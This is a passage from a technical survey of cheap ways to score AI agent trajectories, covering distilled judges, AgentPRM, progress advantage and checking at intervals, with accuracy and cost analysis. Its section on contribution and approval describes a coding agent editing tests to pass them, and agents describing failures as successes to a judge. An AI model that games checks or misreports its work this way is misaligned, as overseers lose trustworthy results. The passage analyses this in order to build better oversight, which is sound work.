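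Using the probabilities makes the judge much more accurate. When the 8-billion-parameter version wrote one answer and Chae and colleagues used only its verdicts, it ranked the person's action first at every step in 14.8% of test tasks. With the probabilities from a single answer, that rose to 48.2%, and with five answers to 63.7%. The verdicts alone allow only a few different scores, so good and bad actions probably often tie. A developer on a tight budget could use one answer instead of five and keep most of the benefit for about a fifth of the cost of generating the answers.

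Web-Shepherd did substantially worse when it was trained without written feedback, and also when it was trained without checklists. Fine-tuned decision models, which might save money by not writing feedback, may therefore judge less well.

The checklist may also reduce how much the judge has to read. The scoring formula includes the instruction, the checklist, the current page and the proposed action, but not earlier pages. A judge that works this way can rely on the checklist and a short history instead of old pages, so the total amount it reads grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square.

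In a review of 60 runs, Chae and colleagues found that the judge often misread the current page because it didn't properly account for earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat itself. It also gave low scores to scrolling that would have revealed the answer, and sometimes put items on the checklist that the site couldn't support, such as using a filter that didn't exist. The score also doesn't measure harm, so an action that deletes somebody's files and one that only wastes time can both get "No" on every item.

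*WebOperator* (2025), a later system for web agents, nevertheless uses the same kind of checklist to rank candidate actions before executing any of them.

### Accuracy on WebRewardBench

Chae and colleagues trained text-only versions of the judge from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, and used Qwen2.5-VL-3B for a version that also reads screenshots. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Training took about 16 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $20 at the $1.19 an hour they assume for a more powerful GPU.

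The Web-Shepherd paper introduces WebRewardBench, a test for judges built from 776 steps in 220 tasks. Each step has one action chosen by a person and four rejected ones, and a judge is right if it gives the person's action the highest score. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The tasks came from WebArena and Mind2Web, a dataset of people's actions on real websites. All the judges below read text and used the same reference checklists.

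| Judge | Steps right, Mind2Web sets | Steps right, WebArena | Tasks with every step right, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40–43% | 39.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 47–52% | 53.6% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35–42% | 37.7% | 5% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 79–80% | 85.5% | 60% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 80–86% | 95.7% | 85% |

The trained judges are far more accurate than the GPT-4o models. On WebArena, the 8B version still judges 94.2% of steps correctly when it writes its own checklists. GPT-4o drops to 34.8% with its own checklists, slightly worse than with none. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini was right on only 5.8% of the WebArena steps, well below chance. It scored each action out of five, so many candidates may have tied.

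However, the WebArena part has only 69 steps, and its task scores differ by multiples of five points, which suggests that it has 20 tasks and that the 85% is 17 of them. The tasks are also short, at about three and a half steps each. Over the 200 steps of the reference trajectory, an error rate of 4.3% would produce about nine wrong rankings, and the error rates on the Mind2Web sets would produce roughly 30 to 40.

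The benchmark may also overstate the trained judges' ability. In both the training data and the test, a model wrote the reasoning for the person's action afterwards, while the reasoning for each rejected action came from the model that proposed it. A trained judge could learn to recognise the difference in writing. GPT-4o-mini also supplied some of the rejected actions in both the training data and the test.

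Training on less data made the 3B judge much worse. With half the instructions, its task score on WebArena fell from 60% to 15%, and with at most three rejected actions per step instead of four, it fell to 20%. These scores again come from only 20 tasks, but the scores on the Mind2Web sets also fell sharply.

### The search experiment

The test on live websites avoids the problem with the reasoning, because every candidate action comes from the same agent. Chae and colleagues used WebArena-lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected grading. At each step the agent proposed five actions, the judge scored them, and the agent took the highest-scoring one.

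| Judge | Success with GPT-4o-mini as agent | Success with GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, no search | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% | 39.39% |

*Web-Shepherd* reports a headline gain of 10.9 points, which is the difference between using the 8B judge and using no search, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The agent solved 57 of 165 tasks with the judge and 39 without search. The abstract describes the 10.9 points as a gain over using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but that gain is 10.3 points, the figure on the project page. A difference of this size over 165 tasks is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. The four-task difference between the 8B and 3B judges could easily be due to chance.

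A poor judge can leave an agent less successful than it would be with no judge. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to judge without a checklist, the GPT-4o-mini agent's successes fell from 39 to 26. On WorkArena, a set of 33 kinds of office task that the training data didn't cover, the 8B judge raised success from 9.4% to 15.8%, while GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised it to 12.4%.

The cost comparison uses the 3B judge, so the 10.9 points and the price belong to different models. Chae and colleagues give costs per 1,000 instances of $4.67 for the 3B judge, $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 for GPT-4o, and so claim that their judge is ten times cheaper than GPT-4o-mini and a hundred times cheaper than GPT-4o. An instance averages 81,287 input tokens and 1,953 output tokens. At that length, the OpenAI figures match prices per million tokens of $5 for input and $15 for output for GPT-4o, and a tenth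 of that for GPT-4o-mini. But OpenAI listed GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 and $0.60, which would make it about three times as expensive as the 3B judge, not ten.

The search table also has no result to match the hundredfold saving over GPT-4o, because it includes GPT-4o only as an agent rather than as a judge. The judges compared were from 2025. A frontier judge from 2026 would probably close part of the accuracy gap, but it would still be expensive to call at every step.

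### Distilling a larger judge in 2026

*OpenWebRL* (2026) is a clearer case of distillation. It trained a web agent that works from screenshots, using GPT-4.1 to decide whether each run had succeeded. To reduce the cost, it collected 12,500 runs from agents during training, had GPT-4.1 label them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on those labeled runs. This judge gives one verdict per run. A step judge needs a label for every step, so 12,500 labels would cover only about 62 runs of 200 steps each.

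*SRR-Judge* (2026) is closer to step judging. It describes a judge that rates and refines each thought-action pair in search agents' runs, and contrasts it with earlier distilled judges, which mostly graded finished text. One of those, JudgeLM, was trained on the verdicts of a stronger model and agreed well with both that model and people. Another method trained the student on labels chosen by a vote across several model judgments.

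Sometimes a smaller general-purpose model can judge well enough without being trained for it. *ParaAgent* (2026) compares two prompted judges on 100 human-labelled runs of agents that use tools. A 27-billion-parameter model matched a 235-billion-parameter one on answer quality, at 89% agreement with people. It did worse on faithfulness to the evidence (76% against 83%) and usefulness (78% against 81%). Both models judged answers, which may be easier than judging steps, but this approach is still worth trying before paying for labels.

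### When the training pays for itself

The number of judgments needed to recover the cost of a small judge is

judgments needed = (labelling cost + training cost) / (large-judge cost − small-judge cost)

with the two costs in the denominator taken per judgment. Suppose a developer spends $1,000 in total, the large judge costs 2 cents per judgment and the small one a tenth of a cent. Each judgment saves $0.019, and the developer breaks even after about 52,600 judgments, or 263 trajectories of 200 steps. A lab training an agent would get there quickly, but a company that examines a dozen runs a month would need nearly two years.

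When the large judge supplies the labels, almost all of the $1,000 goes to labels because training is cheap. At 2 cents each, that buys nearly 50,000 labels. The small judge therefore pays for itself after making about as many judgments as it had training labels. If the developer was already paying the large judge to score runs and kept its verdicts, the labels are free and the small judge pays for itself almost at once. Training a judge on task outcomes also avoids the cost of labelling by a frontier model.

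If each judgment of the reference trajectory costs as much as one of Chae and colleagues' instances on the 3B model, 200 judgments cost 93 cents. Cached prefix judging with a frontier judge costs $13.22 for input alone at the illustrative price, so a $1,000 outlay on the small judge would pay for itself after about 82 trajectories. However, the small judge processes less text, because it relies on the checklist and the current page. The test on short web tasks also doesn't show that a 3B model could follow a 200-step run.

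If hindsight judging is acceptable, GPT-5.6 Luna can label the whole reference trajectory in one call for about 24 cents, compared with 93 cents for the small judge. Training a judge makes the most sense for blocking or choosing actions during the run, or for giving MONA-style rewards.

The 93-cent figure also applies only if the GPU is kept busy. A rented GPU costs the same when it is idle, so at one-tenth of the load each judgment costs ten times as much. Judging the trajectory would then cost $9.34, more than cached prefix judging with Claude Opus 5.5.

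### What the student inherits

A student model sometimes does better than its teacher because training on many labels can average out the teacher's random mistakes. But the student learns the teacher's consistent mistakes as if they were part of the task. Voting among several large models helps only where their mistakes differ.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) concerns one such mistake, in which an agent fails but describes what it did as a success, and the judge accepts the description. A student trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to make the same mistake. Web-Shepherd could have the same problem, since it reads the agent's reasoning alongside each action.

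The paper's remedy is to repeatedly revise the judge's written instructions, without changing its weights, using a small set of runs for which the environment shows whether the agent actually succeeded. A developer could do this to the teacher before buying 50,000 labels from it, because correcting the teacher afterwards means paying for the labels again.

Measuring the student only by its agreement with the teacher won't reveal mistakes it inherited, because copying them raises its score. The developer also needs some labels from people or from checks on the environment. A few hundred would show whether the judge was badly wrong, though they would not be enough to train one.

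Some weaknesses don't come from the teacher. When Chae and colleagues gave their judges better checklists, scoring improved, but only up to a limit that seemed to depend on the model itself. Cleaner labels won't remove such a limit, so it calls for a larger student model.

### Why the labels age

A judge's training labels come from the agents available when the developer collected them. Web-Shepherd's rejected actions came from GPT-4o-mini and some small Qwen models, which made mistakes such as clicking an irrelevant link. A better agent makes fewer of these mistakes. It may reach the right airline and form but then pick a nonrefundable fare, an error that is rare in the judge's training data. It may also find a good shortcut that no annotator took, and the judge may give it a low score.

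Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it also reinforces actions that the judge overrates. After enough training, overrated actions that were rare in the original data can become common. Chae and colleagues found that runs succeeded more often when Web-Shepherd's final score was higher relative to the rest of the run, and they took this as a sign that it would resist such exploitation. But in those runs the judge only picked among five proposals, and an agent trained against it for thousands of rounds would have far more chances to find actions that the judge overrates.

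The search experiment gives some indirect evidence that the judge's training labels go out of date. With the stronger GPT-4o agent, the 8B judge's gain fell from 10.9 points to 7.9, and the 3B judge's from 8.5 to 5.5. This doesn't prove that the labels were out of date, because the stronger agent may have made fewer mistakes that a judge could correct. GPT-4o-mini as judge went from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.9, even though it had no training labels to go out of date. A judge can therefore also become less useful because the agent has become more capable than it is.

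The usual fix is to label new runs as the agent changes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes how WebRL trains its reward model on runs from the current agent to keep the model matched to the agent. However, the survey identifies keeping a judge reliable during prolonged training as an open problem.

To check whether the small judge has aged, a developer can periodically have the frontier judge label 500 steps from the newest runs, which costs $10 in the example above, and compare the two judges' verdicts. If agreement has dropped, the small judge needs retraining. People should check some of the same steps, because relabelling with the same teacher repeats its consistent mistakes.

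Each retraining also adds a cost that the small judge's savings must cover. In the training run of 8,000 trajectories priced earlier, the small judge would make 1.6 million judgments and save about $30,400 before the cost of labels. Retraining it every 1,000 trajectories, at $1,000 each time for new labels and training, would reduce the savings to $22,400. Retraining it every 250 trajectories would cost $32,000, which is more than the small judge saves, so keeping the large judge would be cheaper.

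## AgentPRM and progress advantage: step scores without a frontier judge

Most of the cost of a small judge comes from its labels, and the developer has to buy new ones as the agent changes. But an environment that checks whether a task succeeded provides one free label per run. AgentPRM turns these outcomes into a label for every step and uses those labels to train a small model. Progress advantage needs no labels or extra training, because it computes a score from two existing versions of a language model.

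### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues start from the point that an agent's step often can't be called correct or incorrect in the way a line of mathematics can. An agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button and lose very little. Their model, AgentPRM, therefore estimates the promise of a step, which is the chance that the run will succeed if the agent takes this action and then carries on as usual. If s is the record so far and a is the action, this is written Q(s, a). Progress is the change in promise from one step to the next:

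progress of step t = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

If the chance of success was 0.40 after step 11 and is 0.55 after step 12, step 12 made 0.15 of progress. Xi and colleagues train the judge to predict both promise and progress, with equal weight on each. They argue that a judge trained only on promise makes the agent explore too little. For example, it may discourage the agent from leaving a page to log in, even when the agent must log in to post a comment. When they removed progress from training, results on the agent tasks got worse.

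The subtraction is exact only if the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a website that sometimes fails to load, promise may fall by chance rather than because the agent chose a bad action.

### Turning outcomes into step labels

The usual way to estimate a step's promise without a judge is to let the agent finish the task many times from that step. Xi and colleagues' version runs 16 continuations per step and labels the step 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise. This takes a lot of computing. It also requires an environment that can restore the state from the middle of a run, which is impossible once the agent has, for example, sent a real email.

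Temporal-difference estimation avoids the continuations by using the model's own later predictions as provisional labels. The agent attempts each task 16 times from the beginning. The last step's label is the outcome, and each earlier step's label mixes the outcome with the model's current predictions for that step and the ones after it. With the paper's setting of 0.95 and no discounting, the label for step t of a run with T steps is

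0.05 × (Q_t + 0.95·Q_{t+1} + 0.95²·Q_{t+2} + … up to Q_{T−1}) + 0.95^(T−t) × outcome

Suppose the model currently predicts 0.4 after step 2 of a four-step run and 0.7 after step 3. If the run succeeds, the label for step 2 is 0.02 + 0.033 + 0.9025, or about 0.96. If it fails, the label is about 0.05. Training on both kinds of run moves the model's prediction to somewhere between these labels, and the improved predictions are then used to compute new labels.

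The saving grows with the length of the run. Running 16 continuations from each step of a 200-step run would take 16 × 19,900 = 318,400 further agent steps, compared with 3,200 for 16 complete runs. In Xi and colleagues' much shorter tasks, the continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on one benchmark and 2.8 times as many on another. Judges trained on the continuations were also slightly worse.

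In long runs, though, early labels would consist almost entirely of the model's own estimates. The outcome's share of a label falls below half about 14 steps before the end, and it is about 0.00004 for the first step of the reference trajectory. It could take many rounds of training for outcomes to influence the early labels. A setting closer to 1 would help, but it would make the labels noisier.

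### How AgentPRM performed

Xi and colleagues tested agents in three environments: WebShop, a simulated online shop; BabyAI, a grid world with doors and keys; and TextCraft, a game based on Minecraft's crafting recipes. They allowed at most 6 rounds in WebShop and 20 in the other two. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent at the widest search setting, with about 100 test tasks per environment. The BabyAI figures are average rewards, and the others are success rates.

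| Judge | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned agent, no search) | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Process value model (copies the outcome to every step) | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM does much better than the baselines on WebShop and TextCraft, but barely better than the process value model on BabyAI. The paper's headline claim is that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as these baselines, measured by how much sampling the agent needs to reach a given success rate. This does not measure the cost of labels or of judging a run.

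The search results are also the only ones that test the scores of intermediate steps. Xi and colleagues used only the last step's score to choose among finished attempts and to train an agent by reinforcement learning, so the training experiment doesn't show that AgentPRM's scores would work as a reward for each step.

### Deriving progress advantage

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from a by-product of reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise a model during this training for drifting too far from an earlier version, the reference model. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the trained model gives to action a after record s, and π_ref(a|s) the probability that the reference model gives it. Let Q(s, a) now be the expected reward from taking a, less any later penalties. At each point, training looks for the probabilities that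 maximise

sum over a of π(a|s) × [Q(s, a) − β·log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

where β is the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β·log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − β·log Z(s)

Substituting the solution into the first expression shows that β·log Z(s) is the value of s before choosing an action. The right-hand side is therefore the advantage of a, which is how much better a is than what the trained model can expect at that point. So if training made an action more likely, that is evidence that the action helped.

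Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, which only works when the environment is predictable. Oh and colleagues' result also holds in unpredictable environments, such as when agents deal with customers and websites, because Q already averages over what might happen next.

An "action" in this derivation is a single token, so a score for a whole step has to combine many tokens. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight, and the agent looks up the fare rules in a step of three tokens. The trained model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80, and the reference model gives them 0.20, 0.75 and 0.80. The logarithms of the ratios are 1.10, 0.18 and 0, and their average is 0.43. Another possible step cancels the flight immediately. Its tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.80 under the trained model and 0.20, 0.90 and 0.64 under the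 reference, for an average of −0.39. Looking up the rules scores higher. (β multiplies every score equally, so it can be left out.)

### What the derivation assumes

The formula is exact only if training found the best possible solution and the developer has the true reference model. According to Oh and colleagues, outsiders can hardly check the first assumption, because companies seldom publish their training details. Companies also rarely release intermediate versions of their models, so for most model families the experiments use the public base model as a substitute.

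Oh and colleagues tested this substitution in a small experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games and used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, a game with no randomness, the true reference led to a successful attempt every time, while using the base model as the reference improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. Averaging the weights of the base and final models to make a reference closed about 60% of the gap. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes fail at random, all three references helped about equally, but none came close to a perfect choice.

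Many developers now train without an explicit penalty and instead clip, or limit, how much the model changes in an update. Oh and colleagues show that the result stays close to the reference if every probability does. But clipping normally compares the model with its previous version, so many small changes could still add up to a large one.

### Two readings of the run

A language model computes the probability of each token from the text before it, and one forward pass does this for every token in a finished run. Progress advantage therefore needs two passes, one through each model, and neither model has to generate text. Together, the passes score all 200 steps of the reference trajectory based only on what came before, and they process about 602,000 tokens instead of 30 million. If the agent is the trained model and the developer saved its probabilities during the run, only the reference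 model's pass is needed.

At the cost per token of Chae and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter judge, two passes would cost about 3 cents. With models three times that size, such as the pair of 9-billion-parameter models that Oh and colleagues tested, they would cost perhaps 10 cents. The true figure could be higher, because very long records cost more per token to process. At the illustrative price, a single reading by a frontier judge costs $1.20, and cached prefix judging costs $13.22. The 9-billion-parameter pair needs about 36 GB of GPU memory for its weights.

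The developer needs access to both models' weights or token probabilities, which rules out most frontier agents as the trained model. But the agent being scored doesn't have to be one of the two models. When Oh and colleagues used a small Gemma model and its base version to score runs by two Qwen agents, the scores still predicted success fairly well.

No test used a trajectory nearly as long as the reference trajectory. In the tests on predicting success and locating errors, Oh and colleagues kept only the last 16,384 tokens of each record, which is about 11 steps at 1,500 tokens each.

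### How well the scores work

One set of tests used the score to choose the best of eight attempts on four benchmarks. Average success rose from 33.1% for a random choice to 38.8% with a Gemma agent, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with a Qwen agent. About three quarters of the gain came from WebShop and a set of airline customer-service tasks. On the other two benchmarks, a single attempt without randomness did as well or better, and it costs an eighth as much to run.

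Oh and colleagues also tested how well the score separates successful runs from failed ones. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. On 50 airline tasks, progress advantage averaged 0.78 across four agents, compared with 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On 114 retail tasks, Sonnet did better, with 0.82 compared with just below 0.7 for progress advantage. The airline result is quite uncertain. For one agent, which solved only about six of the tasks, the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96, and Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

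These figures also overstate the method's performance, because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways to combine token scores into a score for a run and reported the best one for each setting. With one fixed rule for predicting success, progress advantage ranked second of eight methods, behind Sonnet, and even that rule came from the same data. A developer would need some runs with known outcomes to choose a rule, so in practice the method still needs some labels.

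Only one test evaluated the scores of individual steps. It used 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and the lowest-scoring step in each run served as the prediction of the decisive error. On one part of the set, progress advantage did almost as well as a model trained specifically to find such errors, although all the methods were often wrong.

### Step credit during training

A related method trains one of the two models specifically to score steps. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pair better and worse runs of the same task and train a second model to prefer the better ones. The reward for a step is again a log-probability ratio, here between the second model and the agent's previous version. The second model learns alongside the agent, so its training data stays current, unlike a distilled judge's, but the developer has to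 train two models instead of one.

Two methods from late 2026 score steps without a second model. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on GiGPO, which runs the agent several times on each task, compares the outcomes of runs that passed through the same state, and credits the actions that led to better results. This comparison can be misleading. In one WebShop example, the agent correctly chose the same product flavour in two runs, but finished one in 8 steps and took a roundabout route of 23 steps in the other. GiGPO scored the same correct click 3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

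AdaStep multiplies the credit at each state by

variance in expected results between actions / total variance in results

The weight is near 1 if the results differ mainly because of the action chosen there, and near 0 if runs that took the same action ended very differently. The two clicks then score 1.07 and 0.35. AdaStep beat GiGPO in every comparison, by between 0.2 and 9.4 points, and added only about 1% to the time spent computing credit. But it works only when several runs reach exactly the same state, which happens in a simulated shop but would be rare for an agent that writes long programs.

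The other method, AttnSR, needs only one run. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. *AttnSR* (2026) traces it backward from the final step to estimate which earlier steps the agent relied on, then divides a small reward among them. The reward is positive if the run did better than the recent average and negative if it did worse, so a harmful step in a good run still gets a positive reward. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent solved 266 of 274 tasks with AttnSR, 252 with an adaptation of AgentPRM, and 250 with ordinary training. Results on two other benchmarks were weaker, and only the ALFWorld gain was statistically convincing. The paper doesn't measure how much time or memory the method adds, and it treats attention as a hint, not proof, that a step caused the result.

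### Contribution and approval

All of these scores estimate how much a step contributes to a measured outcome. If an overseer disapproves of a step for reasons the outcome doesn't measure, the scores can't reflect that.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, and its chance of success is 0.30. Fixing part of the bug would raise this to 0.50, while editing the tests would raise it to 0.95. An accurate AgentPRM would give the fix a progress score of 0.20 and the edit 0.65, but an overseer who read both steps would rank the fix higher. Better labels wouldn't help, because the scores already correctly measure how much each step raises the chance of passing the tests.

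The other methods can also give high scores to steps that cheat. If reinforcement learning rewarded a model for passing tests and the model learned to edit them, it is now more likely to make that edit than the reference model is, so the edit gets a positive progress advantage. If the runs that edited the tests succeeded and the rest failed, the choice of action explains nearly all the variance in outcomes, and AdaStep gives the edit almost full credit. MONA relies on an overseer's forecast partly for this reason. Progress advantage uses only the text up to each action, as prefix judging does, but that doesn't make it a form of approval.

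The objection is weaker where the measure of success already covers what the overseer cares about. In Oh and colleagues' airline tasks, an agent fails if it breaks the airline's rules, and in one example the words an agent used to correctly refuse a cancellation scored well. Companies also train models to avoid harmful behaviour, and some of that may show up in the ratio between the trained and reference models. But a developer can't tell which of the company's preferences a score reflects, and can't add a new one without training again. A distilled judge can at least be trained on labels that mark what the overseer disapproves of.

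Cheap scores could still screen steps for an overseer without replacing it. A developer could compute progress advantage for the whole reference trajectory and send 20 of the 200 steps to a frontier judge. If those steps were evenly spread, the judge's input would cost about $2.35 with caching, instead of $13.22. The tests on predicting success and locating errors partly support this use, as does the finding that one model pair can score another agent's runs.

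However, that evidence is about steps that make a run fail. A screen that sends only low-scoring steps to the judge would miss the edited tests, because they score well. The developer would also have to send some steps with unusually high scores, and probably a random sample. This seems sensible, since a sudden jump in the chance of success is worth checking, but none of these papers tests whether it catches unwanted behaviour.

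The risk of supplementing an overseer with these scores also depends on how the developer combines the two. In search, the overseer could reject unacceptable actions, and the developer could then use the score to rank the rest. Adding the score to the overseer's approval as a training reward is riskier, because promise and advantage both include rewards expected later in the run. This could bring back the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.

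## Judging every few steps: variable-granularity search

A developer who needs an overseer's judgment, not just a cheap score, can reduce the number of judgments by calling the judge only at checkpoints. The most detailed study of how far apart the checks can be tested math problems, not agent runs. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote solutions while a process reward model, the verifier, scored the partial solutions. A "step" was a short passage of text ending at a blank line. Checking every step looked wasteful because the scores often barely changed. For one verifier, more than half of the changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the scale.

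### How the search works

Variable-granularity search has three settings. B1 is the number of partial solutions the search keeps, B2 is the number of alternatives it tries for each, and g is the number of steps between checks. It repeats this cycle:

1. The verifier scores B1 × B2 partial solutions, and the search keeps the best B1.
2. The model extends each of these by g − 1 steps, with no check.
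3. For each one, the model writes B2 alternative versions of the next step, which gives the verifier B1 × B2 candidates again.

If g is 1, the second part of the cycle disappears and the result is ordinary beam search. If g is the length of the whole solution, the verifier only chooses among finished answers, which is best-of-N sampling. For a solution of L steps, the totals are

steps written = B1 × (g − 1 + B2) × L/g

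scores given = B1 × B2 × L/g

Suppose the solutions have 12 steps, and the search keeps 16 partial solutions and tries four alternatives for each. Checking every step requires writing 768 steps and scoring 768 candidates, while checking every third step requires writing 384 steps and scoring 256 candidates.

Judging only every g steps does more harm when the model makes mistakes more often. If each step is right with probability q and the verifier is perfect, the model needs 1/q^g attempts on average to get g steps right in a row. With g = 3, that is about 1.2 attempts for a model that gets 95% of steps right and 8 for one that gets half of them right.

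### Accuracy and compute

Chen and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 90 harder problems from the AIME competition. Their adaptive version chooses g for each difficulty level using a separate set of 250 problems. The table shows this version's accuracy on MATH-500 when g is chosen to maximise accuracy, with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. DVTS is a variant of beam search that explores more varied solutions.

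| Attempts per problem | Beam search | DVTS | Best-of-N | Adaptive g | Compute saved against beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 49% |
| 128 | 89.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 90.1% | 49% |
| 256 | 88.8% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 41% |

The main accuracy gains are 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N, but the 3.6-point gain comes from choosing g on the same problems used for testing. The advantage over DVTS is only two to five problems out of 500, which could be chance. The saving in compute is more convincing than the gains in accuracy.

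However, nearly all of that saving comes from writing fewer alternatives, because Chen and colleagues count each score as if the verifier had processed a single token. Beam search calls the verifier many more times than best-of-N, but the two write the same amount of text, and their compute totals differ by only about 0.5%. In actual running time, the verifier's share was noticeable. By contrast, a developer who pays a frontier judge to read one agent's run spends most of the money on reading and may have no alternatives to cut.

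The best interval between checks varied with the model and the problems. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with a check every third step, while a general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model needed a check at every step on the MATH problems. Harder MATH problems also needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks tended to work better when there was plenty of compute. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helps on AIME, or that the verifier is less reliable there. With a large compute budget, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every second step beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one that checked every step.

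In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) argue, again for mathematics, that larger budgets favour more frequent checks. Their results only partly support this, because on easy problems judging only finished answers still beat more frequent checks at the larger budget, 89.7% to 87.4%.

### Agents judged at intervals

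Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested two feedback schedules on agents that use a desktop or browse websites. The judge gave written feedback either when the agent declared the task finished or every five steps. They also compared an ordinary judge with one that used what they call self-grounded verification, writing down how people usually do such a task before seeing the agent's run. The table gives success rates on OSWorld (369 desktop tasks) and VisualWebArena (910 web tasks).

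| Judge | When it intervened | OSWorld | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary | At the end | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary | Every 5 steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Self-grounded | At the end | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Self-grounded | Every 5 steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

More frequent checks added 0.8 to 1.6 points. Improving the judge added 1.5 to 2.2 points on the desktop and about 8 on the web, so a developer with a weak judge should probably improve it before changing how often it runs. With the better judge, more frequent checks raised success on email tasks from 36% to 47% but lowered it on presentation tasks from 35% to 29%.

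In *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed a data-science agent's work at regular intervals and again when the agent tried to finish. The agent entered competitions on Kaggle, which ranks submissions on a leaderboard. On 38 easier competitions, the reviews raised its average leaderboard percentile per attempt from 51.3 to 61.0. The reviewer also did better than DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model that judges each step. This fits the mathematical finding that a strong judge called occasionally can beat a weak judge that is called constantly, although the two judges also had different instructions.

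Andrade and colleagues compared judging every five steps with judging only at the end of the run, and Naik and colleagues varied the interval only between 5 and 20 turns. Neither group ran the same judge at every step, so the results don't show how much worse an agent performs when the judge skips steps.

### Price and delay on the reference trajectory

With a check every g steps, the judge reads

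(N/g)·s + L·N(N + g)/(2g) tokens

Checking every tenth step of the reference trajectory takes 20 calls and 3.17 million tokens, which costs about $12.70 without caching. The table uses the illustrative prices and counts only input tokens.

| Steps between checks | Calls | No caching | Cached | Average wait after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $121.40 | $13.22 | 0 steps |
| 5 | 40 | $24.76 | $3.56 | 2 steps |
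| 10 | 20 | $12.68 | $2.35 | 4.5 steps |
| 20 | 10 | $6.64 | $1.75 | 9.5 steps |
| 50 | 4 | $3.02 | $1.39 | 24.5 steps |

With caching, judging every fifth step instead of every step saves $9.66, while judging every fiftieth step instead of every fifth saves only another $2.17. Very long gaps save little more because every schedule includes the $1.20 cost of reading the record once. The cost of written reasoning falls in proportion to the number of calls. At 2,000 tokens per verdict, it is $8 for 200 calls and 80 cents for 20.

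With longer gaps between checks, the cache can also expire before it is reused. If the judge checks every tenth step, a five-minute cache expires between checks when each step takes more than 30 seconds. With the one-hour cache, checking at that interval would cost $2.98 on Claude Opus 5.5.

The waits in the last column assume that errors are equally likely at every step. With a check every tenth step, an error right after a check is judged nine steps later, and one on the checked step is judged immediately, so the average wait is (9 + 8 + … + 0)/10 = 4.5 steps. If the agent runs at the same cached prices, it spends an average of 6.6 cents a step on reading, so 4.5 wasted steps cost about 30 cents. Checking every tenth step saves $10.87 per run, enough to pay for about 36 such delays.

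The real wait could be longer, because judges miss errors. On VisualWebArena, Andrade and colleagues found that an ordinary Gemini 2.5 judge recognised 47% of failed runs and a self-grounded one 71%. If a judge had a 71% chance of noticing an error at each check, the average wait would rise from 4.5 steps to 8.6. With a check at every step, it would be 0.4 steps.

Errors aren't evenly spread either. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark of tool-using agents, many of the first errors on web research and Wikipedia questions came at step 1, which means the longest wait before a check at step 10. Failed runs on the Wikipedia questions averaged 5.2 steps, so most would have ended before the first check.

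### One score for ten actions

One score for the last ten steps is enough to decide whether an agent should continue. Using that score for training is harder because the developer has to divide it among ten actions. If nine were useful and one deleted a needed file, giving all ten the same low score discourages the useful ones too.

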